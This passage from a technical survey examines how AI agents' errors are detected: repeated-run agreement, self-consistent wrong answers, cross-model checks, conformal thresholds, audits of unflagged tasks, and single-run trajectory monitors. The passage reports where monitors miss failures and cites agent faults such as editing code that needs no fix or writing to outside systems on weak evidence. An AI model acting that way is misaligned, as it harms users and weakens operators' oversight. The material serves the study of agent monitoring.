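Mehta tried two prompts to prevent these failures. The first told the agent to explain the bug and its plan before editing anything. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second, used only with GPT-5, told the agent to write and run a failing test first, and the success rate was 44.0%. GPT-5's silent failures fell from 19 to 16 with this prompt, but some runs now ended without a patch, and a task with even one missing patch is not counted as a silent failure. Both prompts probably did little because they rely on the agent's own reading of the bug report. An agent that has misread the report will plan the wrong fix or write a test for the wrong behaviour.

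In another experiment on ten tasks, Mehta fixed the bug before the run started and still gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing, but all four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of their runs. An operator who saw five runs submit a patch therefore could not even infer that a bug existed.

Silent failures were somewhat more common where runs were short (the correlation between length and failure was −0.26). This may largely reflect differences between models, since GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps while Claude and Gemini, which had few silent failures, averaged 53 and 79. Flagging short runs would also conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that shorter runs usually go with success.

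### Wrong answers and wrong marks

Mehta's HotpotQA experiment also includes a count of tasks that were consistent but wrong. A task counts as consistent if its ten runs followed at most two distinct action sequences, and as wrong if the majority answer was incorrect.

| Model | Consistent-wrong tasks | Share of the model's wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 61% |
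| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 25% |

A check that flags only tasks where the runs vary would miss most of Claude's errors. Such a check misses a larger share of errors when the model is more consistent. This is partly true by definition, because a more consistent model has fewer varied tasks to flag. Claude followed at most two different sequences on 78% of all tasks, while Llama did so on only 31%.

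Some of these errors are scoring mistakes. The four models produced 67 consistent-wrong cases, 52 of them on hard questions. One annotator read the hard cases and found that in about 30% the scoring rule had marked a correct answer wrong, for example because the agent wrote "Pasek and Paul" and the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Without those cases, the average share of consistent-wrong tasks would fall from 8.4% to about 6.4%, assuming the cases on easier questions are all genuine.

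If a task's reference answer or scoring rule is faulty, an agent that is right on every run is marked wrong on every run. Tasks marked wrong on every run are therefore a good place to look for faults in a benchmark, but their number overstates how often the agent is consistently wrong.

The marking is less of a problem when the right answer can be calculated. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three language models to select genes from the results of a statistical analysis, using a fixed threshold, and compared their selections with those of standard software. Repeated queries usually produced identical selections, but some were empty or contained only wrong genes.

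In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of a fixed misreading inside the model. They call it premature commitment when an agent settles on an interpretation before it gathers or uses evidence that would have changed its course. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded the model's hidden state at the fourth step of each run. The hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers that represents the text so far at one layer of the model. For each question, they averaged the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of runs. Questions with more similar states tended to have less variation in the number of steps (r = −0.35).

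Similarity didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 94 questions with enough data, 62 were answered correctly in at least 80% of runs. Another 21 were consistently wrong, meaning that at most 20% of runs were right and at least 60% gave the same wrong answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the right group and 0.932 for the wrong group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

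However, many of the 21 answers may have been marked wrong by mistake. The 70% accuracy reported for these runs came from a rule that only checked whether one text contained the other. In a later experiment, Mehta and Datta ran the same model on 100 HotpotQA questions with a more lenient rule. The model's accuracy was 92%, and only four questions were consistently wrong. If most of the 21 answers were right, there was little reason to expect the hidden states to differ, and we can learn little about wrong answers from the comparison.

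The later experiment provides better evidence that runs can agree without being correct. At the third step, Mehta and Datta told the agent to commit to a strategy and not to change it. The number of steps then varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy didn't improve. The agent still got all four of the questions it had consistently answered wrong. Compared with no added instruction, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant after correction. An operator who tunes prompts for consistency could therefore get more similar runs without more correct ones.

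The similarity of the texts that the runs retrieved predicted variation in their number of steps better than their hidden states did. Text similarity had a correlation of −0.63 with this variation, and the link with hidden states disappeared after controlling for it. So runs may agree simply because they all found the same page. If that page is the namesake's biography, ten agreeing runs provide little more evidence than one.

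### Larger models and longer reasoning

Better models don't necessarily remove this kind of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions without tools. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

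Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors. The first uses the probability the model assigned to its answer, the second asks the model whether the answer is true, and the third uses semantic entropy. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to detect errors from the model's hidden states. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

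| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best when errors are inconsistent and the worst when they are self-consistent. If all samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is 0, so no correct answer can score lower. The error can at best tie with an equally consistent correct answer, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5 if the entropy is computed from the same samples used to classify the error as self-consistent.

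Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, so that the comparison is between two modes of the same model. Each mode answered every problem eight times, on five benchmarks. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random would be the same,

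C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them equal a. If six runs are wrong and five of those say York, C is 20/30, or 0.67. If all six give different wrong answers, it is 0.

This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The increase also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems on which each mode made at least two errors, so it doesn't arise just because the problems left unsolved with reasoning are harder.

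The practical harm is smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also prevents many errors. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. An analyst who relies on disagreement would have fewer errors to find in a reasoning model, though each would be harder to detect.

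High agreement can be nearly worthless as a sign of correctness on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family (2025). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by only four points. For 28% of the questions, every participant who ran the question got a confident wrong answer, although Ding notes that some questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled.

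Part of that agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 35%. An analyst can test an agent in a similar way by changing something that shouldn't affect the outcome, such as the order of the search results or the wording of the task, and running it again. If the shared answer changes, the original agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. These altered runs should form a separate group, because they are no longer repeats of the same task.

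### Varied runs that are right

Disagreement can also raise false alarms. When a model followed at least four different action sequences across repeated runs of a HotpotQA question, its majority answer was still correct in 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. A reviewer who checked every such task would spend much of the time confirming correct answers.

There is often more than one good way to do a task. For example, two patches can fix the same bug with different code. If the final states match and no required step is missing, the variation is harmless. It makes sense to group runs by outcome first, then compare the paths within each group.

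Sometimes runs appear to disagree only because they word the same answer differently. Mehta looked separately at 21 HotpotQA questions that ask for a comparison, usually with a yes or no answer. Llama was correct in 80% of runs on these questions, but the most common answer accounted for only 62% of runs on average. The correct answers must therefore have been worded in several ways, which the agreement score counted as different answers. Clustering the answers by meaning would avoid this.

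Runs can disagree because the task is underspecified. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting with Alex, and the address book contains two people called Alex. If five runs invite one and five invite the other, the agreement score is 0.5, but checking which runs are "right" won't help because the request is unclear. A good agent would ask which Alex the user means. In Yagubyan's experiments, runs on ambiguous requests were less similar to each other than runs on other tasks. The analyst can recognise such cases by reading one run from each large group and comparing how the agent interpreted the task. If the interpretations differ, rewriting the task will help more than running it again.

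Flagging outliers can also single out the only run that got the answer right, so an outlier score is a reason to read a run rather than reject it. In 69 cases across the four models, a model's ten runs on a hard HotpotQA question followed at least four different sequences. At least one run was right in 27 of these cases (39%). An operator who automatically discarded unusual runs would lose many of these correct answers, and so would a developer who trained the agent to imitate the majority of its own runs.

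### What a second model adds

A second model can expose a fixed misreading that the first model's own runs can't, but only if the second model doesn't share it. Suppose the first model's runs agree on an answer that is wrong 10% of the time. A second model gives the same answer in 85% of the cases where the first is right. The value of its agreement depends on how often it also repeats the first model's mistakes:

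| Mistakes that the second model repeats | Error rate when both models agree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the second model confirms wrong answers as often as right ones, so its agreement is worth nothing.

Tan and colleagues found that a second model rarely repeated the first model's self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They used this finding to build a cross-model probe, in which a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's hidden states estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and the one from the first model's own probe.

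Adding a second model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by an average of 0.06 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and by 0.08 when the sets differed. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from another family helped most. The AUROC was 0.825 without a second model, 0.836 with a smaller Qwen, 0.845 with a small Llama, 0.869 with a large Qwen and 0.879 with a large Llama. The method requires labelled answers for training and access to the hidden states, so it can't be used with most models available only through a provider's service.

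Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to check answers without labels. They run the first model's answer through the second model and calculate how improbable each token is under that model. If the first model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that predicts 1941 will assign "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. A second model of the same size was enough there if it came from a different family. On TriviaQA, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better. Neither this method nor the cross-model probe was tested on agents in these papers.

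Other studies found much more overlap between models' errors. In a small comparison on GPQA, Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

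These figures don't contradict the 9.6%, because they leave out every question the second model got right. They also come from multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few wrong options. The more useful figure for deciding whether to use a second model is the share of all the first model's errors that the second repeats. An analyst can estimate it from a small set of labelled tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Using models from different developers therefore reduces the overlap, but two leading models may still share mistakes.

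Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answers.

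Panels of models that judge other models' work have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Under the formula for dependent runs, ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine is equivalent to about two.

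Comparing runs with a second model's is therefore more useful for finding possible errors than for ruling them out. If two models consistently give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the task is worth checking even though each model's own runs agree. In Mehta's coding experiment, Llama 4 would have been a poor choice for checking GPT-5 because they shared most of their silent failures. Claude would have been a better choice because it had only seven silent failures, so on at least 12 of GPT-5's 19, it either solved the task or submitted no patch in at least one run.

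Even a very different model can repeat a mistake that comes from the task itself. If the bug report is misleading, or a search returns only the biography of another person with the same name, both models start from the same bad evidence. Letting the second agent do its own search is better than showing it the documents the first one found. But when the error comes from the task, a check that doesn't depend on reading the task, such as a test written by someone who knows the intended behaviour, is more likely to reveal the mistake than a second model is.

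## Setting a threshold and checking what it misses

Agreement, entropy and distance to the medoid only rank tasks or runs. To act on the ranking, an operator has to choose a threshold and then find out how many errors it misses.

### Starting from a review budget

The simplest way to set a threshold is to flag as many tasks as people have time to check. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks ten times each, and reviewers can check 240 tasks. The operator sorts the tasks by agreement score and flags the 240 with the lowest scores. This requires no labels. With ten runs, the score has at most ten values, so many tasks will tie at the cut-off. Entropy can break some of the ties, and a random draw can settle the rest.

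Now suppose the majority answer is wrong on 200 of the tasks, and the rule flags 120 of those:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 680 | 760 |

Half of the 240 flagged tasks are wrong, so precision is 50%. A random selection of 240 tasks would contain about 48 errors. If the reviewers correct every error they find, the error rate over all 1,000 tasks drops from 20% to 8%. However, 80 of the 760 unflagged tasks (10.5%) are also wrong, and reviewers who read only flagged tasks won't see them.

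### Auditing the unflagged tasks

Estimating the missed errors takes a second sample, drawn at random from the unflagged tasks. A sample of 100 would contain 10 or 11 errors on average, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.105 × 0.895 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percentage points. If the reviewers find 10 errors, the plausible range is 5% to 18%, which means that roughly 37 to 134 of the 760 tasks are wrong. The rule then catches between 47% and 76% of all errors. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 260 tasks. If the reviewers find no errors in 100 tasks, up to 3% of the unflagged tasks could still be wrong.

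This audit is the only part of the procedure that can reveal consistent-wrong tasks. Their runs all agree, so a threshold on agreement or entropy would catch them only if it flagged every task. Precision among the flagged tasks doesn't measure how common they are, and it could stay at 50% for months while an updated model makes a growing share of its errors consistently.

If there is time for only 240 checks, it is better to review 140 flagged tasks and audit 100 unflagged ones than to review only flagged tasks. Auditors should check each answer against an independent source, because comparing it with other runs of the same task will only confirm it. Mixing the two groups without labels helps keep reviewers from going easy on the unflagged tasks.

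### Calibrating on labelled tasks

An agreement score of 0.9 doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right, as Ding's results for GPT-4.1 showed. The runs contain no information about how agreement relates to error, so any guarantee requires labels.

Conformal calibration is a family of statistical methods that use a labelled sample to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied it to the similarity between a model's sampled answers. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, applied it to the share of votes for the winning answer. For an agreement score, the procedure is as follows:

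1. Draw n tasks at random from those the agent will face, and run each one the usual number of times.
2. Label every majority answer as right or wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, count W, the number of wrong answers that would pass it.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the target error rate.
5. Apply that threshold to new tasks, and abstain on those that score below it.

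The added 1 in step 4 treats the next task as if its answer would also pass and be wrong. The procedure guarantees that a new task receives a wrong answer with probability at most α if the labelled tasks and the new one are exchangeable, as they are when all are random draws from the same source.

Here is an invented sample of 200 labelled tasks with the same proportions as the 1,000:

| Lowest agreement accepted | Tasks answered | Wrong answers among them |
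|---|---|---|
| Any | 200 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 168 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 152 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 134 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 112 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 6 |

For a target of 10%, step 4 allows up to 19 wrong answers, so the threshold is 0.7. This is the same rule as in the example above, where it left 80 errors unflagged. Those errors are 8% of all 1,000 tasks, which is within the target, but 10.5% of the 760 tasks answered. The guaranteed error rate is a share of all tasks, including abstentions, so it would be a mistake to tell customers that at least 90% of the answers they receive are right.

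A target of 5% allows 9 wrong answers and raises the threshold to 0.9, so the agent answers only 56% of tasks. A target of 3% allows 5 wrong answers, but 6 of the unanimous answers are wrong, so the agent abstains on every task.

Gu and colleagues ran into this last problem with Qwen3-14B on 1,300 competition mathematics questions. On 35 of them, all 16 sampled chains agreed on an answer that the grader rejected, but at least 24 of those answers were correct, such as −1/4 where the reference was −0.25. With 200 labelled questions, the procedure abstained on every question in half of the trials at a target of 3%, and in most trials at 2%. Faulty grading can therefore make a strict target unreachable even when the model is good enough to meet it.

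The labelled sample also shows how many more errors reviewers would find by checking more tasks. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 flags 16 more tasks, of which 6 are wrong, so reviewers check fewer than three tasks for each error they find. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 flags 28 more, of which only 3 are wrong, so they check about nine tasks per error. The operator can stop raising the threshold when catching another error is no longer worth the reviewing time.

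### What calibration can't fix

Abstaining improves accuracy only if right answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. Gu and colleagues show that the gain is

p(1 − p)Δ / coverage,

where p is the accuracy without abstention and Δ is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. In the example, 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones pass, so Δ is 0.45. The gain is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.45 / 0.76, or 9.5 points, which takes accuracy from 80% to 89.5%. If Δ is 0, calibration can still satisfy the guarantee by making the system abstain a lot, but the answers will be no more accurate.

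In experiments on grade-school mathematics, a small model's majority vote was right 82.3% of the time. With a threshold on vote share, calibrated with a target of 10%, the model answered 84% of the questions and got 89.6% of those right. On HotpotQA, abstaining barely helped because right and wrong answers had similar vote shares. These models reasoned in writing and used no tools.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof by Kotte that a system with error rate μ must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs to reach an error rate of α, even if the score it uses to decide when to abstain is perfect. If μ is 20% and α is 10%, the system must abstain on at least 11% of tasks. The rule in the example abstains on 24%, and its error rate on the tasks it answers is still slightly above 10%.

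The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, also with a target of 10%, the actual error rate had a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points with 50 labelled questions and 1.1 with 500. With fewer than 1/α − 1 labels (9 for a target of 10%, 99 for 1%), no threshold satisfies step 4.

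The guarantee also doesn't hold when the tasks change. When Gu and colleagues calibrated on an easier set of questions and tested on a harder one, two models had error rates several times the target. Recalibrating with 25 labelled questions from the harder set brought the error rate back under control, though the models answered fewer questions. An operator should also recalibrate after changing the model, the tools or the number of runs.

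The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies models that translate questions into database queries. The same query-execution procedure groups the sampled answers and labels them correct or incorrect, so the score and the label aren't independent. An agent evaluation has the same problem if one judge model clusters and marks the answers, since a misjudgement can affect both the clusters and the marks.

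### Calibrating on good runs only

An operator may have plenty of runs that people have checked and approved but few known failures. These are enough to set a threshold for an outlier score. The operator calculates the score for n good runs, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 good runs and α at 10%, this is the 91st. A new good run is equally likely to fall in any of 101 positions, and only ten of them are above the threshold, so it has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes this approach as inductive conformal anomaly detection.

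The threshold limits false alarms but not missed failures. A random score would pass the same calibration and catch only 10% of bad runs. To limit missed failures, the operator has to calibrate on failures instead. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this with runs in which a robot spilled something. Even with this calibration, agreement scores can't separate consistent errors from consistent correct answers. Six of the 40 wrong answers in the sample of 200 are unanimous, so a threshold that caught 90% of errors would have to flag unanimous answers, and therefore every task.

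The calibration scores must also be exchangeable, and scores from steps within one trajectory usually aren't. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), another robotics paper, therefore reduces each trajectory to its highest score. Runs of the same task are also more alike than runs of different tasks, so using one randomly chosen run per task is safer.

A monitor can meet a false-alarm target without catching any failures if it never raises an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) calibrated an early-warning monitor for agents to a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 48 trained versions, 25 raised no alert on any test trajectory. The risk scores were so coarse that successful runs often reached the highest level, and any threshold that met the target had to be above that level. On a customer-service benchmark, one setting caught 84% of failures with a false-alarm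 rate of 9%, but on command-line tasks no setting caught more than 31% of failures.

### What to do with a flag

The most informative response to a flagged run is to read it, which is easiest next to the medoid of its siblings. The reviewer aligns the two sequences of calls, finds the first difference that matters and reads the tool result just before it. In the refund example, run 8 departs from run 1 at the fourth call, where it issues a second refund instead of sending the message. The agent made a mistake if the first refund had succeeded, but if it had timed out, the agent was retrying, and the reviewer has to check the account to see whether the customer got paid twice.

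The flagged run may be the correct one, so the reviewer should check both it and the medoid against the task. If the runs split into several groups of similar size, one medoid can't represent them all, so the reviewer should read one run from each group.

Rerunning makes sense when a crashed container or a failed search caused the difference, but it is a bad way to settle a disagreement. If an agent is equally likely to give either of two answers, an operator who repeats sets of three runs until all three agree will get agreement by chance after four sets on average. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a retry that repeats less work, in which the system restores the state from just before the faulty step and continues from there. This can undo changes to files in a container, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

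Abstaining suits tasks on which a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. In the example, it would withhold 120 wrong answers and 120 right ones. Escalating to a person or a stronger agent can recover the right ones, and is the sensible default before an irreversible action. The repeated runs for such actions must happen in a copy of the environment, because otherwise the agent will have acted ten times before anyone sees the flag.

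For each flag, the reviewer should record whether the outcome was wrong, whether the process was wrong and what caused it (the agent, a tool, the task or the grader). The operator can use these records to improve the distance measure, but still needs the random sample for calibration, because flagged tasks are wrong more often than the rest.

### Passing runs with a faulty process

Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what counts as an anomaly. Run 7 in the refund example skipped the policy check but still reached the right outcome. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such cases are. They collected 31,264 trajectories from agents built on six models, working on tool-use tasks with automatic checks. Of the 31,135 runs that passed their check, 2,904 (9.33%) were labeled as having an anomalous process.

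The labels cover five kinds of anomaly:

- pressing on after signs that the task is beyond the agent's abilities
- changing something while an important ambiguity is unresolved
- committing to a conclusion on weak evidence
- writing to an outside system before checking enough
- ignoring errors and moving on to riskier actions

The 9.33% figure is only a rough guide. Only 129 runs failed their check, so the checks must have been easy to pass, and stricter ones might also have failed some of the anomalous runs. Another reason for caution is that a language model assigned the labels. When two people labelled 300 runs, the model's labels matched the final human decision on 93.3% of them. But the people found only 25 anomalies, so labelling every run normal would have matched their decision on 91.7%. The human rate of 8.3% is close to 9.33%, but a later round of labelling by the model marked 14.8%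 of the test runs as anomalous.

If the 1,000-task example had process anomalies at OpenClawBench's rate, about 11 of the 120 apparent false alarms would be real anomalies, and precision would rise to 55%. About 63 more would be among the 680 unflagged tasks with right answers. To find these, auditors would have to read the trajectories as well as check the answers.

### Checks that need only one run

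Running every task ten times takes ten times as much compute. Other checks need only one run, but most of them require training data. If someone can write a test of the result, it is the best of these checks because it can catch an error that every run shares.

TrajAD learns from faulty trajectories. Liu, Zhang and colleagues took successful trajectories, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 faulty trajectories, each paired with its original. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. Its macro F1 was 82%, up from 70% before training. It found the exact faulty step and described the error adequately in 54% of cases, up from 6%.

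All of these faults are synthetic, and half of the test trajectories contain one. Suppose TrajAD flags 82% of faulty runs and 18% of good ones. If only 5% of an agent's runs are faulty, 1,000 runs would produce 41 correct flags and 171 false ones, so precision would be 19%. TrajAD also treats redundant steps as anomalies, so it might flag the harmless second policy check in run 6.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains an autoencoder mainly on good trajectories. The network compresses a sequence of steps into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it, which is harder for sequences unlike those in training. It also learns whether a plan fits its task. After training on 5,752 good trajectories, it had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets with faults inserted by GPT-5. It also caught 86% of the trajectories in an outside collection from a security benchmark and 92% in a collection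 of failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection contains good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor but works less well on runs of more than ten steps.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents OAT, a method trained only on successful runs and tested on real failures. OAT reads a language model's hidden state at each step and learns how these states normally develop over a run. In a failed run, it flags the steps that depart most from that pattern. It needed only 103 successful runs, including a fifth used to set the threshold and decide when to stop training.

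OAT had an F1 of 0.44 on 88 failed runs that people had annotated step by step, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5 when asked to find the faulty steps. But two standard outlier detectors that scored each step separately both reached 0.41. OAT takes about a second per run if it has to extract the hidden states first, and a few milliseconds otherwise.

OAT finds faulty steps in runs already known to have failed, so a separate check is still needed to find those runs. Its threshold allows false alarms on 20% of normal steps, so a successful run of 20 steps would have about four flagged steps, and nearly every run would look suspicious.

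A general model can also judge single runs, but it needs a clear definition of an anomaly. GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of the test runs of Liu, Liu and colleagues, although only 14.8% had an anomaly label. Adding the definitions to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's F1 against the human labels from 0.29 to 0.56, and MiniMax-M3's from 0.30 to 0.70. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on 9,809 labelled runs reached an F1 of 0.73 against the language model's labels.

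| Check | Data needed | Reported result | Cost per task | Faults in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated runs (Mehta) | None | AUROC 0.62–0.78 | Nine extra runs | Real |
| TrajAD | About 57,000 labelled trajectories | Macro F1 0.82 | One pass of a small model | Synthetic |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good trajectories, plus synthetic faults to set the threshold | F1 0.88–0.94 | 32 ms | Synthetic, plus outside failure collections |
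| OAT | 103 successful runs and hidden states | F1 0.44 for faulty steps | About 1 second | Real |
| OpenClawBench detector | 9,809 labelled runs | F1 0.73 | One pass of a medium-sized model | Real runs, labelled by a model |

The scores aren't comparable, because the tests differ in what counts as a fault and how common faults are. Good results may also not carry over to other agents. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin (*The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*) predicted a coding agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89 from how its reasoning moved between broad plans and fine details. The same signal didn't work on multiple-choice science questions or on another model's traces.

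Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence during a run did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Anyone using a single-run detector should therefore compare it with an equally simple baseline, such as run length.

Single-run detectors don't rely on disagreement between runs, so they could in principle catch errors that all the runs share. But a detector trained on an agent's successes may not flag a run that searches, retrieves the namesake's biography and answers "York", because successful runs follow the same steps. The random audit should therefore cover the tasks that none of the operator's checks flagged.
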